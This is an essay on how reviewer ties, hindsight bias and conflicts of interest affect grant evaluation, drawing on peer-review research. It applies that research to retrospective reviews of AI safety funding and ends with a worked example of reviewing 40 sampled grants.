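Researchers can't tell from one report whether its writers' ties affected it, but they can measure the effect of ties across thousands of reviews if some reviewers had ties to the people they judged and others didn't. Most such studies of grant committees and journals have found that reviewers favour people close to them and work close to their own. In the most careful of these studies, the same reviewers also judged that work more accurately. In one experiment, the reviewers who knew a subject best were the harshest.

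### Telling bias from expertise

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications. She counted a reviewer as tied to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Good scientists get cited more, so a committee that funds the people its members cite may just be funding good scientists. Li needed a measure of quality for every application, including the rejected ones. She describes her solution in an earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they describe, and they often publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li looked for articles that each applicant published on the same topic within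 a year of the committee's meeting, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those articles eventually received.

Li also had to compare applicants with similar reputations. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and typically read eight to ten applications, and temporary members, who read one or two. The two groups are similar as scientists, but the permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members.

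A biased reviewer should then help every applicant in her area, good or bad, while a well-informed one should help the good applicants and hurt the bad ones. The chances of funding in this table are invented to show the difference.

| Application | No tie | Tie adds bias only | Tie adds expertise only | Tie adds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
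| Strong | 35% | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Li found both effects. In the draft, a tie to one more permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. She attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, about as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But the committees also responded more to quality when the applicant had a tie. She estimated that an application one standard deviation better (about 300 more citations) was 2.0 points more likely to be funded if the applicant had no tie to a permanent member, and 3.3 points more likely if the applicant had one.

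She then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated tied applicants like everyone else. About 2.7% of the decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. In the published article, she concludes a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

This is a small net benefit, and the finding depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. Li acknowledges that if scientists cite well-connected people more than their work deserves, her method will count some bias as good judgment. Ties were also far from the committees' biggest problem. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funded.

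Ties can also do harm that citations don't measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field that looks "very clubby" may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. Students put off in this way would never apply for a grant, so they wouldn't appear in her data.

### When the tie is personal

Li's result is weak evidence about how reviewers treat their friends, because NIH rules barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application. She measured only the ties that these rules allowed. Two Swedish studies looked at more personal ties.

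In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold published an analysis of applications for medical research fellowships. *Where are the female science professors?* recounts that Sweden's press freedom law gave them access to the reviewers' scores. Applicants affiliated with a committee member scored 0.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 than their publications and other characteristics would predict. The research council barred committee members from scoring applicants they were tied to, so the extra points came from other members of the committee.

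Wennerås and Wold also found a large bias against women. In a 2008 paper in *Scientometrics*, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on later applications and found that women had a 10% advantage, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had a bonus of about 15%. The council seems to have dealt with the bias against women within a decade, but not the bias toward applicants with ties to reviewers.

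The research council replied in the Swedish medical journal *Läkartidningen* that ties and high scores could occur together without nepotism, and that only further research could establish the cause. This objection is reasonable because strong departments probably supply both good applicants and committee members, and counting publications may not fully correct for that. The Swedish studies are therefore good evidence that applicants with ties did better, but weaker evidence than Li's that they did better than they deserved.

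### Judging finished work

All these committees were predicting what applicants would do. A tie might matter less in a retrospective review, where the work is finished and everyone can read it. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, tested this with 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, not how important or original it is.

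The study measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors was one step away, a co-author's co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was at least three. It then compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same manuscript, from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were. The study's model predicts that the closest reviewers would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant 20.4%.

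Nepotism doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. Reviewers two steps away from the authors scored papers about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did, though neither group had much to gain from favouring them. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the likelier cause is that connected scientists belong to the same school of thought and share views about which methods are sound. If so, removing an author's friends from the panel won't remove the bias.

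The researchers had no measure of the papers' quality, so they couldn't tell whether the close reviewers were too kind or the distant ones too harsh. Authors had also nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their papers, and they presumably chose people who already liked their work. That would make the effect of closeness look larger than it is.

An older study they cite suggests that ties can also help in judging finished work. In 1994, David Laband and Michael Piette found that when an economics editor shared an institution with an article's authors, the article received about four more citations on average than other articles. They thought editors used their connections to attract good papers.

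### Experts who mark down their own field

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment designed to remove the effects of friendship and reputation. A US medical school invited short research proposals on a group of related diseases and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 usable evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

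Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a 10-point scale between the closest and the most distant. They think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. They argue that self-interest doesn't fit the pattern, although an expert who wanted to hold back a rival would also give low scores. Gallo (2016) also reported that reviewers with more expertise tended to be harsher, but found that the seniority of reviewers and applicants mattered too.

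This seems to contradict Li, but the two studies measured different things. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and had found their work useful enough to cite, while Boudreau's evaluators knew the subject but not who the applicants were. Knowing a subject may make reviewers stricter, and knowing and respecting the applicant may make them kinder. Somebody who reviews a former colleague's interpretability project may be subject to both effects, so it isn't safe to assume that the review is too generous.

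Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, though they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. For a hits-based funder, a panel that dislikes unusual ideas could still do more harm than one that favors friends.

### When the sponsor pays for the research

None of these studies covers a reviewer whose income depends on the people she is judging. The best evidence on financial ties comes from medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, has found that research paid for by makers of drugs and devices reaches favourable conclusions more often than other research. The usual checks on a study's quality don't explain the difference.

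The sponsor of a drug trial can influence the result without anyone lying. For example, it may compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The closest parallel in AI safety is an evaluation that an AI company pays for or controls access to. A grantee reviewing its funder is a looser parallel, because the funder doesn't usually design the review.

### An insider and an outsider

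Suppose a project's true value is 6 on a 10-point scale. An insider who likes the team's approach overrates it by 1 point on average, and her judgments vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. An outsider has no bias but knows much less, so his judgments vary with a standard deviation of 2. If *n* reviewers of the same kind each make an independent judgment, the expected squared error of their average is:

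$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *b* is the bias the reviewers share and σ is the standard deviation of each reviewer's random error. The expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2 for a single insider and 0 + 4 = 4 for a single outsider. The insider is therefore the better choice, and would be with any bias below about 1.7 points.

| Number of reviewers | Insiders' expected squared error | Outsiders' expected squared error |
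|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

With three reviewers, the two kinds of panel are equally good, and with more, the outsiders are better. Averaging cancels random errors because some are too high and others too low. It can't cancel the insiders' bias, because that bias raises all their scores by 1 point. Even the average score of a thousand insiders would have an expected squared error slightly above 1, and their close agreement would make the wrong answer look reliable.

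The outsiders lose their advantage if they all make the same mistakes. Anyone who had searched online for the LTFF's early grantees, as Sempere did, would have missed the same unpublished work. If outsiders share 30% of the variance in their errors, their expected squared error can't fall below 1.2, and the insiders are better at every panel size. Insiders with opposite biases would do best. If one overrates the project by 1 point and another underrates it by 1, their average rating has an expected squared error of only 0.5.

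But a small squared error doesn't guarantee a good choice between two projects. Suppose the insider overrates only her friends, and must compare a friend's project worth 6 with a stranger's worth 6.5. If errors follow a bell curve, she will wrongly prefer her friend's project 64% of the time. The outsider will make that mistake 43% of the time, even though his individual scores are less accurate. If the stranger's project is better by 2 points, both will choose wrongly 24% of the time, and if the gap is any larger, the insider is more reliable. Her bias is most harmful in close decisions between people she knows and people she doesn't.

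The *PLOS ONE* figures suggest that, for a journal that uses two or three reviewers, random disagreement between reviewers is a much bigger problem than co-author bias. After adjustment, direct co-authors scored papers about 0.23 points higher than the most distant reviewers, which adds about 0.05 to the squared error if the distant reviewers were right. Random disagreement between reviewers of the same paper added roughly 0.6. About 11 co-authors would have to review the same paper before their shared bias mattered as much as the noise left in their average score.

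### Does this carry over to AI safety?

No published study seems to have measured how ties affect reviewers of AI safety work. A study like Li's would be nearly impossible because she found a small effect and AI safety is a small field. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point in the chance of funding would take about 120,000 applications in a simple comparison of tied and untied applicants, and the LTFF made just over 820 grants in its whole existence.

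An experiment like Boudreau's would be more realistic, since it needed only 150 proposals. But it also needed 142 evaluators, and one former grantmaker counted only 70 to 90 people in and around AI safety grantmaking. Many of those people would recognise a proposal's author even with the name removed.

The bias could well be larger in AI safety than at the NIH. NIH rules had already excluded closer ties, so the ones Li studied were citations, whereas the disclosures around the 2017 OpenAI grant included a shared house and an engagement. Li's finding that expertise slightly outweighs bias is little reassurance about ties that close. A spouse may know a great deal about a grantee's character, but that knowledge would have to be much more useful than a fellow specialist's to make up for the likely bias.

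Bias also has fewer chances to cancel out in AI safety than at the NIH, which had about 180 standing committees, each covering a different area, and let unsuccessful applicants resubmit twice. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money in AI safety, so any mistaken preference it has affects most of the field. Asking several of its grantees for a second opinion may add little if they hold the same views about which research is promising. If Teplitskiy and colleagues are right about schools of thought, this would be true even of reviewers who had never met the people they were judging.

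The insider's advantage may also be larger. A journal reviewer can read the whole manuscript, but much of what matters about an AI safety grant never becomes public, such as why a project stopped or whether a company used its results. Outsiders can learn some of this if somebody shows them the files, as Longview did for Townsend. Such access reduces an outsider's errors without giving him the insider's friendships, but it doesn't replace years of experience with the subject.

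Li could tell expertise from bias only because she had a measure of quality that didn't come from the committees, and such a measure would be the hardest part of her study to reproduce in AI safety. Citations would be a poor substitute, because the people who cite a paper often also review grants. A funder could still have tied and untied reviewers score the same projects. With the errors assumed above, 25 projects would usually be enough to detect a 1-point difference between an insider and an outsider. But the difference alone wouldn't show which of the two was closer to the truth, a problem Teplitskiy and colleagues also faced.

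## What makes a retrospective review more trustworthy?

The most helpful remedies have to be in place before anyone knows how a grant turned out. If a funder writes down in advance what it expects, reviewers can catch hindsight bias much more easily. It is harder to deal with not knowing what would have happened without the grant. Disclosure, the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, can make advice worse.

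### Forecasts recorded when the grant is made

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Its grantmakers can include a few forecasts in the internal case for each grant, each with a probability, an event and a date. One forecast gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Somebody later marks each forecast true or false.

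By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto (2022) published the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions*, the source of the percentages here.

| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
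| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Prieto judged Open Philanthropy reasonably well calibrated, except above 90%, where it had only eight forecasts. A commenter on the forum copy of the analysis thought this too generous, because small errors in the same direction at both ends of the scale are together evidence of overconfidence. A reply agreed that there was some overconfidence. The slope of a line fitted to the ten points had a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to just under 1, where 1 would be perfect calibration.

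For hits-based giving, the first row matters most. Its average forecast was 6%, so two or three of the 44 events should have happened, and five did. That could easily be luck, since five or more would happen about one time in eight if the forecasts were right. Six years of forecasting had produced too few long shots to show whether the staff could judge them.

Calibration also isn't the same as knowing which grants will work. About half of the scored events happened, so someone who answered 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The Brier score measures both qualities by averaging the squared gap between each forecast *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

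$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Open Philanthropy's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. They distinguished likely events from unlikely ones only weakly, which is unsurprising because staff made most of them in seconds or minutes. A reviewer can trust them as a record of what the grantmaker thought, but shouldn't assume that staff considered them carefully.

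The results also call for caution because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could have interpreted an ambiguous result generously. Some forecasts predicted the forecaster's own later decisions, such as an 80% chance of wanting to renew the grant. Of the 1,345 forecasts that had come due, 45% had not been marked true or false. Many were waiting for a renewal decision, while others were too vague or would have taken too long to check. Prieto gives no separate figures for AI safety.

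No later calibration figures seem to be public. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but says its own grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

GiveWell publishes the forecasts for its global health grants. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with results, out of 660. The errors were similar to Open Philanthropy's. For example, 25% of the events that staff thought 10–20% likely happened. Staff also underestimated how long work would take, including their own analyses.

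In 2025, GiveWell compared two old grants with its original estimates. It had expected a $17 million vaccination grant in Nigeria to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimated 7,900. For a vitamin A grant, its estimate of deaths prevented by the first two years of spending fell from 2,200 to 450. Because the original estimates had separate parts, staff could identify which were wrong. Vaccination had cost about $20 per child instead of $40, and fewer Nigerian children than expected lacked vitamin A. Twelve days after publishing, staff found and corrected errors in their calculations, as they explain in GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*.

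GiveWell is still reviewing its own grants, and its death figures come from a model, but it can at least measure costs and vitamin levels. An AI safety funder could split its expectations in the same way, into whether the researcher will finish the tests, whether a company will use them, and whether they will change a decision, which is the only one that is really hard to check.

### What a usable record contains

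A reviewer can't tell from numbers alone why anyone wanted to make a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) write-ups are a better record because they gave reasons before the results were in. In one, Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the fund, recommended $30,000 for a PhD student studying how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired the way the student worked but thought this line of research very unlikely to solve the main problems. He relied on other researchers who liked it, and wrote that without their support he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one of that size.

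A reviewer who reads this would know that Habryka had not been confident about the research. If it turned out well, she would also know to credit the researchers whose advice he took. He was equally frank about a $10,000 grant for somebody to study AI safety. He said he was least sure of this one among the grants he recommended that round, and that he accepted less checking because it was the smallest.

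Other entries are less detailed. Another manager supported three $30,000 research grants mainly because the directions seemed promising and he learned a lot from talking with the recipients. He disclosed that he had founded a company with one of them, and said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, would assess the work. Naming an assessor in advance is good practice because it stops a funder from choosing a friendly one later. But MIRI wasn't an ideal choice, since it received $50,000 from the fund in the same round.

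None of these entries includes a probability, a deadline or a definition of success. Adding all three to Habryka's reasons and doubts would take the grantmaker a few more minutes and give a reviewer most of what she needs.

### Hiding the result

A good record doesn't stop a reviewer who knows the result from being influenced by it, and asking her to ignore the result hardly helps. It is more reliable to have one person assemble the original file and another, who doesn't know what happened, judge the decision from it.

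*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise for trainee Israeli intelligence officers. They receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and estimate how likely an attack is. Year after year they fail to predict it, although Israelis commonly regard the war as a failure to see the obvious. Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps. It isn't a controlled test, and experienced analysts might do better than trainees, but a reviewer could use the same method to check a claim that something was foreseeable.

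A retrospective review is more trustworthy when reviewers receive the complete file. Someone who knows that a project failed may pick out the documents that mention its weaknesses, and those weaknesses will then seem obvious to the reviewers. Mixing in some rejected applications would also help. If reviewers rate these as highly as the funded ones, either the funder's selection added little or the funder knew something the reviewers don't.

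One drawback of blinding is that the reviewer knows only what somebody wrote down, which may be very little for a small grant. She may also recognise the project, since the field is small. She can judge only the decision, so someone else has to find out what the grant achieved.

When it's too late to hide the result, a reviewer can explain how the opposite could have happened. In a 1988 experiment, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which was supposedly correct and asked how likely they would have thought it without knowing. Hindsight bias was less common among those who first had to give one reason for each diagnosis. A reviewer needs only one or two reasons, which takes a few minutes per grant. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that asking people for ten reasons made the bias worse, apparently because they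 struggled to think of that many and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

### Comparing grantees with people who missed out

A reviewer can't learn from any of this what would have happened without the grant. The best evidence on that comes from comparing applicants who barely got funding with those who barely missed it. The two groups should be very similar, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the grant.

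Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, made this comparison for Dutch researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Over the next eight years, those just above the line won more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and his colleagues found no sign that this was because the first grant had enabled better work. Having won a grant seemed to help people win more, and those who missed out also applied less often. Manifund counted later funding as proof that an early grant to Timaeus had succeeded, and these results are a strong reason not to do that.

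In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system by more than 10 percentage points. But those who stayed published more highly cited work than the narrow winners. The departure of weaker scientists could explain some of this difference, though the difference seemed too large for that to explain all of it. A reviewer who compared grantees only with rejected applicants still in the field would miss the people who had left, and driving people out may be the main harm of rejection.

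A lottery makes the comparison between funded and unfunded applicants more reliable. The funder rejects the applications it considers poor, funds any that are clearly outstanding, and draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. The comparison then doesn't rely on assuming that applicants on either side of a cutoff score are alike, and a grantmaker can't nudge a friend's score over the cutoff. The drawback is that some money goes to projects the funder would have ranked a little lower, but this matters little if the funder can't really tell them apart.

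The LTFF had some of the data needed for a near-miss comparison. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. But rejected applicants often find money elsewhere. In the April 2019 round, the managers recommended two grants that the organisation overseeing the fund hadn't approved. Private donors paid for both, so comparing those projects with the ones the LTFF funded would reveal almost nothing about the effect of funding.

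Small sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a funder picks 20 of 40 good applicants by lottery, and a grant raises their chance of success from 25% to 50%. A standard statistical test would detect even this large an effect less than 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the funder would need about 115 applicants. If the successes that matter are rare and a grant raises their chance from 2% to 5%, the funder would need almost 1,200. That is more than all the grants the LTFF ever made, and only a fraction of those were close to the funding cutoff.

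Several funders could pool their results, or track more common outcomes, such as whether people still work in the field two years later. Even then, the comparison would measure a grant's effect only on borderline applicants, not on the strongest ones, who may account for most of a hits-based funder's value.

### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal removes a reviewer who has a conflict of interest. Funders have debated it mainly as a rule for making grants. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) published a draft LTFF policy under which managers would recuse themselves from applications by a partner or close relative. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would have to disclose this publicly if it made the grant. The draft treated close friends much the same way, and counted a friend as close if the manager spent about four hours a month with them.

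One commenter thought this far too lax. Habryka replied that often only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict. Jonas Vollmer, another commenter, pointed out that a recused manager could still share what they knew with the others. Habryka doubted that busy part-time managers would pass this knowledge on. A later internal version of the policy mostly followed Vollmer's suggestion, but allowed the fund to go ahead despite a conflict if nobody else could evaluate the application properly.

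Habryka's objection, that a grant can fall through while managers look for someone impartial, is weaker for a retrospective review, which can usually wait a month. When a reviewer is recused from a grant, someone else should review it so that it stays in the sample. A second reviewer could have judged the five grants that Sempere left out of his audit.

The LTFF's rules no longer apply because the fund has closed. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict, from telling the people who approve the grant to bringing in an independent reviewer or requiring recusal. The policy covers renewals, when staff score many of their old forecasts, but the public summary doesn't mention retrospective reviews. At the Survival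 and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn leaves the choice of grants to others, which is a kind of recusal but doesn't address the choosers' own friendships with applicants.

Outsiders see little of what Coefficient Giving's staff disclose. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 it generally stopped publishing these disclosures and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few in place, including those about the OpenAI grant. A commenter on Habryka's draft said the change made him trust the organisation's work significantly less. *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests protecting privacy by letting a grantmaker declare a conflict and step back without saying what the conflict is.

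Publishing more might not have helped as much as that commenter hoped. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Those who gained from a high guess suggested about $20 on average when they didn't disclose this and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough. Their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18, which left them worse off and the advisers better off.

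The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that a warning made them feel freer to give biased advice. The effect may be smaller for a grant reviewer, who has a reputation to protect and isn't paid more for giving more praise. But her readers, like the people guessing at the coins, still wouldn't know how much to discount her praise after learning that she once worked with a grantee.

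Disclosing a reviewer's conflict of interest is most useful to someone who can act on it. A funder who learns of the conflict before the review begins can choose another reviewer. Someone reading the finished review can only guess how much the conflict biased it, but is still better off knowing to look for a second opinion.

### Paying outsiders and protecting critics

Hiring an outsider helps only if she doesn't depend on the funder's goodwill for her next job. Good evidence that the method of payment matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors for some factories were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central pool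 and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

AI safety funders could copy much of this by paying into a common pool that assigns reviewers at random and pays them the same whatever they conclude. A second reviewer could repeat a few of the reviews without warning. Checking reviews this way would be harder than re-measuring smoke from a chimney, since two honest people can disagree about a research agenda. If most of the pool's money came from Coefficient Giving, reviewers would still depend on it for money, even if its staff had no say in who got the work.

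Anonymity protects critics who fear losing a grant or a job, but it also prevents readers from checking whether those critics have conflicts of interest. Trusted people could check for them, as someone suggested in a reply to Omega's critique of Redwood, but nobody seems to have tested how well this works in AI safety.

### The argument for formal criteria

In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group argued that the large AI safety funders choose grants informally and subjectively, with no written scoring system. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties, where federal law required published scores. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He thought written criteria would keep grantmakers from favouring whatever appealed to them and let applicants know what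 they had to achieve. Grantmakers could still overrule the scores if they explained why.

He had a stake in the argument. Five large funders had turned his group down, and it had just stopped operating. He also wanted them to spend much more on advocacy, which was his group's work. But he printed two of the rejection letters in full, so readers can confirm that they contain no scores and little about how the funders weighed his group's strengths. He also sent the funders a draft a week before publishing and made corrections.

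Several grantmakers replied to him. One worried that an advocacy group scored on how many meetings it held with congressional staff would hold more of them, including useless ones. Someone from the LTFF said that its managers deliberately worked from different principles, and claimed that no functioning fund had formal criteria. That claim is wrong, because the homelessness programmes have them. Another grantmaker had come to think that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that people mostly had to make qualitative guesses.

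The claim that funders have no criteria is also a little too strong. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, though it didn't say how much weight each received. Longview said it made numerical predictions for the grants it recommended.

Counting apartments is easier than telling whether a policy paper reduced the risk of catastrophe, so a points system might make guesses look more precise than they are. But even rough criteria help a later reviewer if they are dated. She can check whether the grantmaker followed them, and nobody can quietly change the standard to suit the result.

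### Reviewing 40 imagined grants

Suppose a fund made 200 AI safety grants in 2023 and in 2026 wants to know how well it chose. It hires a lead reviewer with no ties to its staff, who draws 40 grants at random from the full list, including any the fund kept private. She publishes her method before she looks at any results. A sample this small is still likely to miss some of the biggest successes. If the fund had four huge successes, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains none of them. She can also ask the fund to nominate its best grants, but she should describe those separately and leave them out of the success rate.

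An assistant collects the original files and removes anything written after the decision. He copies out what the grantmaker hoped for in each case, and the review uses that as its definition of success. Suppose 28 of the 40 files contain a probability. The lead doesn't estimate how confident the grantmaker was in the other 12 cases, because nobody can tell afterwards.

She then gives each file to two reviewers who have no ties to the grantee. People with ties may contribute facts in writing but don't score anything. For six grants she can't find anyone competent without ties, so she picks two reviewers with opposite views of the research and publishes the totals with and without those six grants. She can't rule out that all the reviewers share mistaken ideas about what good safety research looks like.

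The reviewers judge the decisions before learning any results. For each project, each reviewer writes down one way it could succeed, one way it could fail, its probability of success and whether she would have funded it. Suppose both reviewers would have funded 25 of the 40 projects, neither would have funded six, and they disagree about nine. In seven cases, a reviewer recognises the project and knows how it ended. The lead marks those judgments because they may be biased.

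Two other people find out what happened. They search for published work and then write to every grantee, because some results never become public. They find that 14 grants succeeded and 18 didn't, and they can't tell whether the other eight did. The success rate in the sample is therefore between 35% and 55%. For all 200 grants the range is wider, roughly 22% to 69%, because the sample may not be representative. Some of the 18 may still succeed, so the lead sets a date to check them again.

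Next she compares the results with the 28 recorded forecasts. If the forecasts average 40%, the fund expected about 11 successes in this group. Suppose it had ten, with five results unknown. That is consistent with the forecasts, but also with a real chance of success of 30%, so the comparison could reveal only severe overconfidence.

For each of the 14 successes, she asks other funders whether they would have paid for the work and asks rival researchers how soon they would have done it. Her informed guess is that six probably wouldn't have happened within two years without the grant and five probably would have. She can't tell about the other three. She also looks up the 15 applicants who came closest to getting a grant and describes what they did next, but doesn't calculate an effect from so few people.

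All this might take 100 working days: half a day for each of the 80 readings, a day per grant to trace results, and 20 days for everything else. A commenter once guessed that reviewing three years of LTFF grants would take a similar amount of time, four to six months.

Before publishing, she sends the draft to the fund and the grantees, corrects factual errors and prints any disagreements that remain. Individual grantees can stay anonymous, provided a second outsider has checked some of the files. Her summary might read:

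> We drew 40 of the fund's 200 grants at random. Fourteen achieved what the grantmaker hoped for, 18 have not done so yet, and we could not judge eight. Reviewers who read only the original files would mostly have made the same grants, although they knew the outcome in seven cases. The results are consistent with the fund's own forecasts, but also with the fund being moderately overconfident. Between six and nine of the successes probably needed the grant. Our sample is too small to show whether the fund is good at finding rare, very large successes.
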